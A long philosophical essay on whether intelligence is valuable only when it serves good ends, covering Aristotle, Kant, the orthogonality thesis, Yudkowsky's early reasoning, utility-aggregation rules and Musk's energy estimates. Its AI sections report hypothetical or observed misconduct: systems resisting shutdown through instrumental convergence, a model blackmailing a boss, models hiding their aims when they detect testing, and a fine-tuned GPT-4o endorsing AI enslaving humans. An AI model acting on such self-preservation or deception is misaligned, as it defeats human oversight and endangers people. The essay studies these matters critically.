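Aristotle distinguished cleverness from practical wisdom in Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Cleverness is the ability to achieve whatever goal a person has chosen. It deserves praise if the goal is noble, and otherwise it is mere smartness. Practical wisdom requires both cleverness and a good goal. Aristotle thought that only good people can see which goals are good, because wickedness deceives us about where our reasoning should start. He thought a bad man who calculates correctly will get what he was after, but that it will be a great evil for him.

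Aristotle did not think good character was enough either. He held that children and animals can be naturally brave, but that bravery without reason does harm. He compared it to a strong body that stumbles badly because it can't see. A kind nurse who has never heard of germs may carry an infection from bed to bed. So anyone with good aims has a strong reason to want more intelligence, even if it isn't good in itself.

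Kant, in *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785), held that only a good will is good without qualification. Intelligence, wit and judgement are desirable in many respects, but they can become "extremely bad and mischievous" if the person who uses them has a bad will. He thought the same of courage, wealth, health and even happiness. He also included self-control, which people often treat as part of good character, because coolness makes a villain much more dangerous and also more abominable in our eyes.

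"Good ends" can mean what a person is trying to do or what happens as a result. Kant thought that a good will keeps its full worth even if bad luck prevents it from achieving anything. Suppose a chemist who cares only about money invents a drug that saves a million lives, while a devoted colleague works for thirty years on a drug that fails. Kant would admire the colleague, but the patients have more reason to be glad of the first chemist's work. People who say that AI must serve good ends usually mean results, and they care about aims mainly because aims help predict what a person or machine will do next.

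The same mind can also serve very different ends. Fritz Haber worked out how to make ammonia from the nitrogen in the air, which led to fertilisers that now help feed billions of people. He also directed Germany's first large chlorine gas attack, at Ypres in 1915. Asking whether Haber's intelligence was good or bad as a whole is pointless unless we separate the two uses. A government deciding whether to fund a powerful AI model faces a harder version of this problem because it must judge millions of uses before most of them happen.

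### What misused intelligence is worth

The conditional view leaves open what intelligence is worth when it serves a bad end. It might be worth nothing, be bad in itself, or keep its value but be outweighed by the harm it does. People who say a swindler "wasted" her talents could mean any of these.

Suppose that a forger plans her crimes superbly. If she used the same skill to run a hospital, the skill would be worth 10 points in itself, apart from the patients she cured. Her forged cheques do 50 points of harm to the people she robs. In another version of the case, the bank stops every cheque and nobody loses anything.

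| What misused intelligence is worth | The fraud succeeds | The fraud fails |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 − 50 = −50 | 0 |
| It is bad in itself | −10 − 50 = −60 | −10 |
| It keeps its value, but the harm outweighs it | 10 − 50 = −40 | +10 |

When the fraud succeeds, the total is negative in every row, so people can agree to stop the forger without agreeing about the value of her mind. The failed fraud distinguishes the three claims because it has no victims, much as Moore's isolation test removes everything except the thing being valued. An early follower of Hurka would give the failed fraud 10 points, since Hurka's measures of rationality don't depend on what a plan is for. Aristotle's phrase "mere smartness" suggests zero. Kant's remark about the villain suggests a negative number, because he thought the villain's coolness made him worse as well as more dangerous.

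Someone who chooses zero can still think intelligence is more than a tool. Korsgaard's *Two distinctions in goodness* (1983) separates two questions: whether we value something for its own sake or for the sake of something else, and whether its value lies in itself or comes from another source. In Langton's (2007) summary of Korsgaard's complaint, moral philosophy became confused by ignoring the difference. Intelligence could be like Korsgaard's enamelled frying pan, which people prize for its own sake but only because it is useful. A judge's grasp of a difficult case might be worth having for its own sake, but only because she wants to decide the case fairly.

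Moore thought that a part keeps its own value in any whole, but that the whole can differ in value from the sum of its parts. This allows another way to reach a negative total. He could give the forger her usual 10 points for planning and subtract 20 for the combination of skill and malice. The result is −10, the same as if the planning itself had turned bad. On the strict test of intrinsic value that Hurka describes, the loss has to belong to the combination, while the looser usage lets us assign the −10 to the planning. For somebody deciding whether to create more intelligence, the total matters much more than where we record it.

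No single number seems right for every case. When a torturer studies his prisoner to learn what she fears most, his insight makes him worse, even if she escapes before he can use it. But ingenuity doesn't seem to make a burglar any worse when he digs a clever tunnel into an empty vault. This may be because the torturer's understanding is part of his cruelty, while the burglar could have used much the same engineering to dig a drain.

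Even the modest claim that more intelligence is always good in one respect, however bad the results, depends on whether intelligence keeps its value when misused. If misused intelligence is worth nothing or less, then adding a million brilliant swindlers, for example, would bring no benefit to set against the harm to their victims.

### Intelligence and aims

If intelligence helps malicious people do more harm, it presumably also helps generous people do more good. The effect of more intelligence then depends on how many people and machines have good aims, and on whether intelligence changes those aims. If they became kinder as they became more intelligent, raising intelligence would help produce the good aims that make it valuable, and there would be much less to worry about.

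Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, contrasts two views of how reason relates to values. Hume thought that reason tells us how to get what we want but not what to want, so a perfectly rational being could have any values. Kant thought that some values are more rational than others and that a fully rational being would also be fully moral. Chalmers points out that if Kant was right and intelligence goes along with rationality, machines that design ever more intelligent machines might produce a "morality explosion" as well as an intelligence explosion.

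Chalmers gives several reasons for caution. Kant may have been using "rationality" for something that already includes morality, in which case a machine could be extremely intelligent without being rational in his sense. Intelligence could also affect values without improving them. Even if Kant was right, a machine that can work out better values for itself might reject the ones its developers gave it, making it harder for them to control. Chalmers leans towards Hume but says he can't be certain.

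The philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to show how reason alone could lead to morality. Anyone who acts wants to achieve something, and nobody can achieve much without some freedom and well-being. Gewirth argued that every agent must therefore claim a right to these things and, to be consistent, must grant the same right to every other agent. The doubtful step is from needing something to having a right to it. A machine could recognise that it and a hospital both need electricity, and still take the hospital's supply. It would have made no factual mistake, and it would be inconsistent only if it had already claimed a right to electricity.

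### The orthogonality thesis

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the best-known statement of the view that intelligence and aims are independent. Its orthogonality thesis holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom's examples include counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, calculating digits of pi forever and making as many paperclips as possible. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph, where a point's position on one axis doesn't limit its position on the other.

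Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He shows how this differs from being reasonable with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pains in the usual way except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday to avoid a pinprick next Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom doesn't say whether it is, but points out that the man could still be very good at planning. For example, he could find the right dentist, negotiate a discount and arrive on time for a very painful appointment on a Tuesday.

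Hume's view would support the thesis, but Bostrom argues that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. If some moral beliefs do motivate whoever holds them, a machine might still have other desires strong enough to override that motivation, or it might become very intelligent without acquiring those beliefs. It might also work so differently from a human mind that it has nothing we would call a belief or a desire. A defender of Kant would have to rule out all three possibilities.

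Stuart Armstrong, then Bostrom's colleague at Oxford, admits that the thesis is false if taken literally. A mind that wanted to be much less efficient would not stay intelligent for long, and a mind whose goal took five planets' worth of material to describe could not function. In *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), Armstrong argues more narrowly that highly intelligent agents can have more or less any final goal, provided the goal is manageable and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence. He claims only that high intelligence puts extremely little constraint on the goals of machines people could actually build.

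Armstrong then asks what someone who denies the thesis has to believe. If the goal is counting the sand on Boracay, the denier has to say that no efficient sand-counting machine could exist, and that a rich society with a million years to work on one would fail. It would also follow that a society determined to count the sand itself could not do so. This is very hard to believe. Such people might count sand for a further reason, such as a reward, rather than as a final goal, but if people can plan brilliantly for a goal they don't care about, it's difficult to see why a machine could not plan just as well for the same goal when that is its only goal.

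Armstrong also lists scientists of very different characters, including the humanitarian Charles Darwin, the vindictive Isaac Newton, and Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological weapons programme during the Second World War. The list shows that brilliant people can be cruel, but a few famous examples can't establish whether they are cruel more or less often than other people.

The thesis has the same limit, because it is about what is possible, not what is likely. Some very tall people are bad at basketball, but a coach choosing among strangers will still pick the tall ones. Intelligent minds might likewise tend to have good aims even if nothing guarantees it. Bostrom and Armstrong refute the view that intelligence automatically makes a machine safe, and Armstrong advises AI designers to work on a machine's goals as well as its abilities. Someone who expects more intelligent machines to behave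 better on average can accept all of this.

An aim can also be dangerous without being wicked. Chalmers imagines a very powerful system that values scientific progress and is merely neutral about human existence. He thinks we couldn't expect humans to survive for long in a world it ran. Part of the reason is what Bostrom calls instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different final goals to pursue some of the same means. A system that makes paperclips and one that researches cancer can both use more money and computers, and each has a reason to avoid being switched off before it finishes. Even if each of a powerful system's ends is harmless in itself, the system will be good for us only if it also gives weight to what it would damage in pursuing them.

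### Heylighen's reply

In the most recent challenge to the thesis, *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, the systems theorist Heylighen (2026) argues that intelligence and values can't be separated in any mind that has to cope with the real world. An animal killed by a poisonous berry can't learn from the mistake or leave more descendants, so animals evolved a dislike of bitter tastes. When an animal spits out a bitter berry, it is both judging the berry to be bad and predicting that the berry would make it ill. Knowledge and values evolved together because both helped animals to survive.

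The second part of the argument is that an intelligent agent could think about far more things than it has time for. A chess player has about thirty possible moves at each turn, and a game lasts about sixty turns. That makes 30⁶⁰ possible games, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. Nobody can examine them all, and life offers many more options than chess. An agent therefore has to ignore nearly everything, and Heylighen says it can use its values to decide what is worth attention. He calls the difficulty of making this choice the frame problem. On this view, Bostrom's paperclip maker would never conquer the world, because it would get stuck considering the endless possible obstacles to making paperclips.

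Heylighen thinks that language models avoid this problem because they learn from human writing, which contains human values as well as facts. Models pick up both when they learn which words are likely to follow others. A model completing the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly continue with something like "wrong". Heylighen says there is no chance that a model asked for a more efficient paperclip factory will suggest using human flesh as a raw material.

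Heylighen makes a good case that an intelligent agent needs some values to guide its attention, but it doesn't follow that those values must be good. By his own account, evolution shaped animals' values to help them survive and reproduce, which is as true of a wasp that lays its eggs inside a living caterpillar as it is of a loyal dog. Chess engines are also a problem for the argument, because they beat every human player without examining every possible game, using filters that serve only the aim of winning. Heylighen could reply that chess is a closed world with fixed rules, but fraud isn't, and a skilled swindler still notices at once what matters about a lonely pensioner.

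His point about training text is more useful. In 2012 Bostrom expected that a simple goal such as counting sand would be easier to give a machine than anything like human values. That was a reasonable guess if programmers had to write the goal themselves. Developers today begin with a model trained on an enormous amount of human writing, which mostly condemns murder. This gives the model a head start that a randomly chosen mind would not have. But the head start comes from the writing, so a model trained on different writing might start somewhere worse.

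Heylighen also argues that language models have no goals of their own and take their goals from their users. If so, the value of their intelligence depends directly on their users' ends. He accepts that some users will be criminals or terrorists, and that a model trying to help an honest employee keep her job might look for material to blackmail her boss. He therefore wants developers to train models to refuse some requests and avoid some methods. His position is close to the conditional view, with people responsible for ensuring that the condition is met.

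### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Eliezer Yudkowsky is now one of the best-known opponents of building superintelligence. He and Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. As a teenager he believed building superintelligence was the right thing to do, and in 2008 he wrote a series of essays about how he changed his mind.

In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, Yudkowsky says that his parents used to tell him that experience mattered more than intelligence, often when they were about to do something foolish. He concluded that people who played down intelligence didn't understand it. He thought that everybody, himself included, needed to be smarter, and he had no hope of ruling over anyone. When somebody told him that intelligence has nothing to do with being a good person, he thought they were in denial. He reasoned that he had used his intelligence to work out his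 own ethics, and that nobody could explain the prisoner's dilemma to a chimpanzee. He decided that a superintelligence would surely be supremely moral.

This shows that morality takes some intelligence, as Aristotle also thought. A chimpanzee can't keep a contract. But a person who understands contracts perfectly can still break one, so understanding isn't enough to make someone moral.

By 1997 Yudkowsky wanted an argument that nobody could escape. *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* reconstructs it from memory. He began by admitting that he didn't know whether life had any meaning. He then compared the expected utility of building a superintelligence with that of not building one. To find the expected utility of an action, we multiply the value of each possible result by its probability and add up the answers. If life has no meaning, he reasoned, then every result has a value of zero. With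 *p* as the probability that life does have meaning, the advantage of building is:

*p* × (value of building − value of not building) + (1 − *p*) × (0 − 0)

The second half is zero whatever the value of *p*, so the possibility that life has no meaning cancels out. Yudkowsky concluded that we can always act as if life has a meaning. People had argued for thousands of years without discovering that meaning, so he thought the problem was probably too hard for humans and that we should build a superintelligence to solve it.

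When people objected that the machine might kill everybody, he argued that either killing everybody was right, in which case a superintelligence would know better than we did, or nothing was right, in which case building the machine wasn't wrong.

The algebra is correct. If two actions have equal value in some situation, that situation can't help us choose between them. Yudkowsky later noticed that the algebra would work equally well if everything were worth 100 instead of zero. His mistakes were in what he put into the formula. He took "meaning" to be a purpose so compelling that any sufficiently intelligent mind would adopt it. Perhaps no such purpose exists, but it doesn't follow that all results are equally good for us, because a mother would still want her children to live. He also assumed, without saying so, that people use "right" to mean whatever would compel every possible mind.

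We can see how much this matters by putting numbers into his formula. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that such a purpose exists, and that if it does, the machine would discover it and do 100 points of good. Yudkowsky would have counted everything else as zero, so building comes out 10 points ahead. Now suppose that if no such purpose exists, the machine kills everyone, which we count as a loss of 100. Building then scores 10 − 90, or −80, so including the possibility he had left out reverses the result.

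Yudkowsky's doubts began in 2000 with what he thought was a small flaw. According to *That Tiny Note of Discord*, it occurred to him that some people might prefer not to be killed by an AI even if life had no meaning. He could answer that if nothing is right, respecting people's preferences isn't right either. But those people would still have a reason to oppose his project now, and he had hoped to show that nobody had any reason to fight over superintelligence. He also thought of Brian Atkins, who was paying for his research institute and would probably prefer to stay alive. Yudkowsky didn't want to take money from a man who might regret giving it.

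So he started working out a fallback morality that programmers could build into an AI in case it didn't find one for itself. He now considers this the important step, because it made him think about how a machine would come to have any values, instead of trusting it to find the right ones.

The final break came a few years later, while he was writing a science fiction story. *My Naturalistic Awakening* describes the plot, in which a physical effect forced certain outcomes to happen without any mind behind it. He already had two examples of processes that produce unlikely results, human intelligence and natural selection, and this third one made him see what they had in common. Each is an optimisation process, which he describes as squeezing the future into a narrow region of what is possible. People may find it natural to ask a wise agent to reconsider its goals, but it is much less natural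 to expect this of a process that just makes some outcomes happen. He realised that such a process could steer towards anything.

Yudkowsky then looked again at the AI he had designed in 1997 to seek the meaning of life. He concluded that it would have wiped out humanity for no purpose, something he had missed for six years. The AI would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stores of energy that nobody would use.

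He says that he was good at finding flaws in other people's arguments but didn't look nearly as hard for flaws in his own, and that having a clever proof made him feel he could leave "intelligence" and "meaning" undefined. He blames these habits rather than his love of intelligence. His change of mind is not in itself evidence for the orthogonality thesis, since other people have thought hard about the same questions and still expect superintelligence to be benevolent. It is useful because he states so clearly that, for this expectation to hold, the machine must find out what is right and then care about it.

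### Evidence from AI models

Philosophers had to argue about this with imaginary machines. Developers can now test real ones, though none of their tests settles the whole question.

If a company found its newest model more capable than the last one but also more deceptive, that would be a counterexample to the idea that every improvement in ability improves conduct. It would not show that greater ability caused the deception, because the model's training could have caused it. The model's final goal might not be bad either, just as a student who copies her homework may only want to please her teacher.

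In May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic published *Teaching Claude Why*, which describes experiments on older versions of the company's model Claude. A model trained to give people good advice about ethical dilemmas almost entirely stopped misbehaving in a test that placed it in fictional dilemmas, although advising someone else is a rather different task. Training on stories about AIs that behave well also helped, as did training on documents explaining how Anthropic wants Claude to act and why. A model trained directly on cases like those in the test scored better on the test but did no better in separate audits.

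These results support both sides to some extent. The training changed how the model behaved without making it more or less capable, as we would expect if ability and aims can vary separately. But reasons seem to have carried over to new situations better than examples of the right answer did, which a follower of Kant might find encouraging. It would be more encouraging if the model had found the reasons itself, but Anthropic's researchers chose them, and the experiments don't show that a model would have resisted well-written training material that gave bad reasons.

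Research on emergent misalignment suggests that training a model on a narrow task might change the ends it serves more broadly. Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote computer code with security holes and didn't warn the user. The examples contained nothing about ethics or politics. Afterwards, the model gave malicious or alarming answers to about a fifth of a set of ordinary questions, including answers in favour of AI enslaving humans. The original model gave none. When the users in the training examples instead asked for the same faulty code for a computer security class, the model did not change in this way. Apparently, the change occurred because the assistant in the original examples was harming somebody who trusted it.

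This is a fairly direct example of what Armstrong described. GPT-4o was capable for its time, and a small amount of training made its conduct much worse. The result is also hard to reconcile with Heylighen's confidence that a model's training text will keep it decent. But he could find some support in it, since it shows that a model's habits are connected. If each aim could vary independently, teaching a model to write bad code would not affect its opinions about slavery. However, these connections can spread bad conduct as easily as good conduct, and *Teaching Claude Why* seems to describe good conduct spreading in the same way.

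Mazeika, Yin, Tamirisa and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied whether models have consistent preferences. They asked each model to choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as receiving some money or saving a person's life. A model that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no stable ranking. The larger and more capable models made such inconsistent choices less often, and a single ranking predicted their choices better.

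Consistent preferences aren't necessarily good ones. GPT-4o's choices implied that a human life was worth several times as much in some countries as in others, which few people would defend. Greater consistency might even make bad aims more dangerous, because an agent with stable aims is more likely to achieve them. More capable models also had more similar preferences. This could be because they all reasoned their way to the same moral truths, or because they were trained on much of the same internet text. And the models chose between short descriptions, so the results may reveal little about what a model would do with real money or real lives.

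Heylighen cites other studies in which models that reason better also do better on tests of moral reasoning. Some of the tests use the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages, which run from self-interest through obeying convention to acting on universal principles, and recent models seem to have reached the highest stage. These results count against the idea that intelligence makes moral understanding worse. But a dishonest person could also do well on such tests, and might do better than an honest person who had never studied ethics.

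### What would settle it

Intelligence can almost certainly go with bad aims, since one clear example is enough to show this and history includes many intelligent people who had them. It is still unclear whether greater intelligence tends to improve aims, and if so, by how much.

The best test would separate intelligence from everything that usually changes with it. When a company releases a more capable model, it has usually also changed the training text and improved the safety training, so we can learln little about the effect of intelligence from the model's better behaviour. Researchers could train a series of models on the same text, with the same safety training, and vary only their size and the amount of computing power. They could then give some of the models bad aims, as Betley and colleagues did by accident. If the more capable models examined those aims and gave them up without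 being corrected, and did so across several kinds of training text, Kant's view would look much stronger. If they pursued the same aims more skilfully, or hid them better, that would favour Hume.

Even then, a capable model might detect that researchers were testing it and behave well until the tests ended. The researchers would have to observe it when it has no evidence that anyone is watching, or learn to identify its aims from its internal workings. Results from models slightly more capable than people also might not hold for a superintelligence, which could discover reasons that no human or earlier model had considered.

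People would also have to agree about which aims are better. Suppose every model above a certain level of ability refused to help run factory farms, whatever its training. Some people would see this as the first sign of Chalmers's morality explosion, while others would ask the developers to fix it.

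## What "total" assumes about distribution

Even if people agreed about which ends are good, and every mind served those ends, the claim that more intelligence makes the world better would still require a way to tell which of two worlds contains more. This is easy if one person learns to reason better and nobody else changes. If some people gain intelligence and others lose it, the comparison requires adding up intelligence across people.

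### Can we add up intelligence?

Test scores do not provide a unit of intelligence that can be added up. A girl who answers 30 questions correctly probably reasons better than a boy who answers 15, but she isn't twice as intelligent, since the ratio would change if the tester added some very easy questions. The original intelligence quotient doesn't provide a unit either, though it looked more like a real quantity. Legg and Hutter explain that testers divided a child's mental age by her actual age and multiplied by 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a normal twelve-year-old scored 120. Mental ages can't be added, because two six-year-olds working together can't do what a twelve-year-old can.

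Modern IQ scores only compare a person with a group, and testers choose how widely to spread the scores around the average of 100. According to Legg and Hutter, one standard deviation is commonly 15 points in the United States and 25 in Europe. A person two standard deviations below the average therefore scores 70 on the American scale and 50 on the European one. Three such people total 210 points on the American scale and 150 on the European one, while two average people total 200 on either. The choice of scale changes which group counts as having more intelligence, even though both scales put the five people in the same order.

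Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute measure, partly because some machines might outperform others by many orders of magnitude. Their formula for what they call universal intelligence is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every μ in E

- π is the agent, which could be a person, an animal or a program. Formally, it is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each possible next action.
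- μ is an environment, such as a maze or a game of chess. It is a rule that takes the same history and gives the probability of what the agent will observe next and how much reward it will get.
- E is the set of all environments that follow computable rules and never pay out a total reward of more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
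- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so simple environments count for more.
- Σ means adding up the results, and Υ(π) is the agent's final score.

Suppose there were only two environments, a guessing game that takes 3 bits to describe and a maze that takes 5. Their weights would be 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that can expect a reward of 0.8 in the game and 0.4 in the maze would score 0.8/8 + 0.4/32, or 0.1125. The real formula covers infinitely many environments, and no program can calculate K for all of them, so anyone using the formula has to approximate it. The formula does give sensible results in simple cases. For example, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it excels in one complicated environment and is useless in almost all the others.

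The formula adds up one agent's results in different environments, and Legg and Hutter don't define a sum over agents. We could add several agents' scores ourselves, but the total would be hard to interpret. Even a perfect agent can't score more than 1, because the environments' weights add up to no more than 1. A hundred copies of the agent in the example would have a combined score of 11.25, even though they might all get stuck in the same corner of the maze.

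We could instead treat a group as one agent, because the formula puts no limits on what goes on inside an agent. This is a better idea, but the group's score wouldn't be the sum of its members' scores. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move. He won after a long struggle. The voters, advised by strong young players, did much better than most of them would have done alone, but they did not become 50,000 times as good at chess. How well a group thinks depends heavily on how its members work together, and humanity seldom acts like one agent seeking one reward.

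Newer definitions have the same problem. Chen proposes defining intelligence as the ability to predict the future and benefit from the predictions, which he thinks would allow fair comparisons between people and machines. But predictions overlap. If a thousand astronomers predict the same eclipse, people don't learn a thousand times as much about it as they would from one.

### Counting energy instead

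Energy and computing power can be added, which may be why people who want a total for intelligence often count one of them instead.

Elon Musk does so regularly. In January 2026 he predicted that AI would be smarter than all of humanity combined by 2030, and Business Today's *Davos 2026* (2026) reports that he called electrical power the limiting factor. In July, according to Advanced Television's *Musk* (2026), he predicted that AI computing power would exceed the sum of all human intelligence within five years. This comparison assumes that computing power and human intelligence can be measured in the same units.

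In a June post quoted in Business Today's *Could AI make money irrelevant?* (2026), he estimated that using a millionth of the Sun's power for AI would give "much more than a million times the intelligence of all of humanity". He didn't show how he calculated this, but we can try to reconstruct it.

The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so a millionth of its power is 3.8 × 10²⁰ watts. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so eight billion brains use 1.6 × 10¹¹ watts. Musk's AI would therefore use about 2.4 billion times as much power as all human brains combined, and it would have 2.4 billion times the intelligence of humanity if it got as much intelligence out of each watt as a brain does. It would still have a million times as much intelligence as humanity even if machines needed 2,400 times as much energy as brains to do the same thinking.

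The weak point is the assumption that energy converts into intelligence at a fixed rate, which isn't true even of people. A brain uses nearly as much energy when someone is watching television as when they are proving a theorem, and if everybody forgot how to read tonight, the world's brains would still use about 160 gigawatts tomorrow. A good program on a laptop can solve problems that a bad one could not solve with a whole data centre. The rate might also fall as energy use grows. If intelligence rose by one step each time energy use increased tenfold, 2.4 billion times the energy would bring just over nine steps.

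Musk may have derived his figure differently. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he said that civilisation uses much less than a trillionth of the Sun's output, so reaching a millionth would mean increasing our energy use by "much more than a million". That is correct for energy, but the June post applies the same multiple to intelligence.

A December version is more careful. Sina Finance (2026) reports Musk as saying that AI could have quadrillions of times the intelligence of humans if solar energy can be turned into computing power efficiently. Engineers can measure how efficiently a chip turns energy into calculations, but nobody has a comparable way to measure how efficiently calculations become intelligence. Musk is probably right that machines with so much power could solve vastly more problems than people can, but that doesn't make "a million times the intelligence" a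 meaningful quantity.

### Two worlds of a thousand people

Suppose we could measure intelligence in units that add up across people, like litres of water. Imagine two worlds with 1,000 people in each. In the equal world, everyone has 10 units. In the unequal world, one person has 20,000 units and the other 999 have 1 each. The table compares four ways of deciding which world is better.

| Rule | Equal world | Unequal world | Better world |
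|---|---|---|---|
| Add up everyone's units | 10,000 | 20,999 | Unequal |
| Count only the highest | 10 | 20,000 | Unequal |
| Count only the lowest | 10 | 1 | Equal |
| Add up the square roots | About 3,162 | About 1,140 | Equal |

Taking square roots makes each extra unit count for less the more a person already has. Raising someone from 1 unit to 4 adds as much value as raising someone else from 9 to 16.

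"More intelligence is better" doesn't mention distribution, but anyone who adds up the units to decide which world is better has already assumed that a unit is worth the same whoever has it. On that assumption, a large enough gain for one person makes up for any loss to the rest. In the unequal world, 999 people out of 1,000 have a tenth of the intelligence they would have had in the equal one. Somebody might have good reasons to prefer that world, but they would be taking a position on distribution.

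People who value intelligence only for its results could reject all of these rules and ask how everyone lives instead. If the one brilliant person cured the others' diseases and grew their food, the 999 might live longer and more comfortably than anyone in the equal world. But she might also do nothing for them, and we can't tell which from the units alone.

### What perfectionists say about adding

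Perfectionists, who think excellence is good whether or not anyone enjoys it, need some rule of this kind if they want to judge whole societies. In *Perfectionism*, Hurka considers several and rejects simple addition. The faults of addition are easiest to see when the number of people changes. A third world, with 30,000 people at 1 unit each, would have a higher total than either of the others, though nobody in it could think any better than the dullest person in the unequal world.

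The philosopher Derek Parfit found the same difficulty with well-being and called it the repugnant conclusion. If we simply add up well-being, a large enough number of lives barely worth living is better than a smaller number of wonderful ones. Hurka thinks this is even harder to accept for excellence than for other values. It's hard to believe that a world without Bach would be better than one with him if it had enough extra people who could barely play a nursery rhyme on the piano.

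Averaging avoids this result, since the third world's average is only 1. But it implies that the unequal world would be better if the 999 people died, because its average would rise from about 21 to 20,000. Hurka defends a compromise between adding and averaging, in which each further life adds less value the more lives there already are.

The choice between adding and averaging intelligence matters more when companies can copy minds. Suppose a company starts a million copies of a mediocre AI model. If we add, the world has improved enormously, but if we average, it may have become worse, although nobody has lost anything. Neither answer is very convincing, and we would want to know what the copies are for.

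Some perfectionists count only the highest achievements. In an early essay, Nietzsche wrote that people should live for the benefit of "the rarest and most valuable" individuals and not for the majority. Hurka (2022), in *Nietzsche como um filósofo perfeccionista*, interprets him as wanting society to make its few best members as excellent as possible, and calls this rule "maximax". The rule favours inequality even if everybody is equally talented, because picking a few people arbitrarily and devoting all of society's efforts to them would produce the highest achievements.

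Few people would say that society should make its happiest members happier and ignore everyone else. Hurka thinks the equivalent rule for excellence has a real but disturbing appeal, and he is right that we often judge excellence by its best examples. We remember a period of music for its greatest composers, and the many dull symphonies from the same years don't lower our opinion of it. But we can remember a period for its best work without thinking that the other people alive at the time didn't matter.

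Nietzsche probably did not hold this theory. Rutherford (2018), in *Nietzsche as Perfectionist*, argues that several of Hurka's quotations describe how aristocrats see themselves, and that Nietzsche was not telling everyone else to agree with them. He also points out that the early essay relies on the idea that nature has the goal of becoming conscious of itself, which Nietzsche later gave up. That idea resembles Kurzweil's picture of a universe waking up. In his later work Nietzsche held that nature has only the value people give it, and on that view nobody could show that the unequal world is objectively better.

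A less extreme view counts everyone but gives extra weight to greater excellence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version in which a life with twice the excellence of another has more than twice its value. We could model this by squaring everyone's units, which gives the equal world a score of 100,000 and the unequal world about 400 million. Thomas Nagel gave a reason for accepting some inequality of this kind. He thought that creating the best things a society can is just as important as spreading what is merely good enough, and that creating them requires specialised training for people with unusual gifts.

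The extra weight is believable only if it is limited. Seeing a Picasso may be better than seeing a Braque, as the encyclopedia puts it, but it isn't infinitely better. But if the weight is limited, enough small achievements can outweigh a great one, so the repugnant conclusion returns. If we square the units, just over 100,000 people with 1 unit each are enough to outweigh the equal world.

### Equality and public money

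Perfectionists can also be egalitarians, for example by holding that a person's first gains in ability matter most, as the square roots imply. Learning to read changes a person's life more than learning a seventh language does.

Another way, which the encyclopedia also describes, is to value everyone's progress equally and argue that great inequality is a poor way to maximize the total. A teacher may achieve much more in an hour with a child who has never understood fractions than with the school's best mathematician. A perfectionist who reasons like this can add up everyone's progress and still spread resources widely, because she doubts that concentrating them would produce a larger total. The example of the two worlds assumes that concentrating resources would do so.

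Spinoza thought that the most important goods, such as understanding, were not competitive. My understanding Pythagoras's theorem doesn't stop you from understanding it, and I may even be able to help you. The Victorian philosopher T. H. Green went further and thought that inequality held back the rich as well as the poor. On his view, people can develop fully only in a society whose members have roughly equal power and status, so the person with 20,000 units would not develop fully either.

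The rule that counts only the lowest resembles John Rawls's principle that economic inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst off. But Rawls applied this principle to things like income and opportunity, which people want whatever their other goals are. He did not think a just state should rank its citizens by how excellent their minds were.

To find fair principles, Rawls imagined people choosing them without knowing their own talents, their position in society or what they would consider a good life. They would still know general facts about subjects such as economics and psychology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, he argued that they would choose two principles, the first of which guarantees equal basic rights and liberties. Accepting a public standard of excellence instead would be risky, because someone who agreed that the state should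 promote intelligence above everything else might turn out to be a monk who thinks prayer is more important, or a farmer who wants to be left alone.

Rawls later argued more generally, in *Justice As Fairness*, that a democracy's public idea of justice should be as independent as possible of controversial philosophical and religious doctrines. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)*, he treated disagreement about such doctrines as effectively permanent in modern societies. On this view, a government may fund AI research to cure diseases, because people with very different beliefs want to be healthy, but it shouldn't tax the farmer to increase the amount of intelligence in the universe.

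Perfectionists answer that a state can respect its citizens by explaining its reasons to them, since people can change their minds. Joseph Raz added that valuable parts of our culture might not survive if the state refused to support any ideal. These are good arguments for subsidising an opera house, because the farmer pays only a small share and can otherwise ignore it. They are weaker when the policy would change the farmer's whole society, including his chances of earning a living.

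### Contests and vaccines

Suppose everyone in the equal world keeps their 10 units except one woman, who goes from 10 to 20,000. This isn't a change for the worse under any of the four rules, because the total, the highest and the sum of the square roots all rise, and the lowest stays the same. But the other 999 people may still lose out. If the woman takes up competitive chess, for example, none of them will ever win another tournament. They may also benefit, since a vaccine she invents would protect them even if they couldn't understand her explanation of it.

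Economists call something a positional good if its worth to its holder depends on having more of it than others. Intelligence is positional when people use it to win a contest. If a medical school has 100 places and 500 applicants, a tutor who raises one applicant's mark by ten points may get her a place she would otherwise have missed. But if tutors raise everyone's mark by ten points, the same 100 people get in, even though all 500 families have paid for lessons.

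The lessons may still be useful, though, because the applicants have learned some chemistry, and patients will benefit if the new doctors remember it. Many uses of intelligence mix positional and shared benefits like this. A lawyer who becomes better at arguing in court mostly wins cases that another lawyer loses, but one who learns to write clearer contracts can keep both sides out of court. A trader who predicts a share price a second before everyone else mainly takes money from slower traders, whereas one who predicts a bad harvest months ahead may give people time to store grain.

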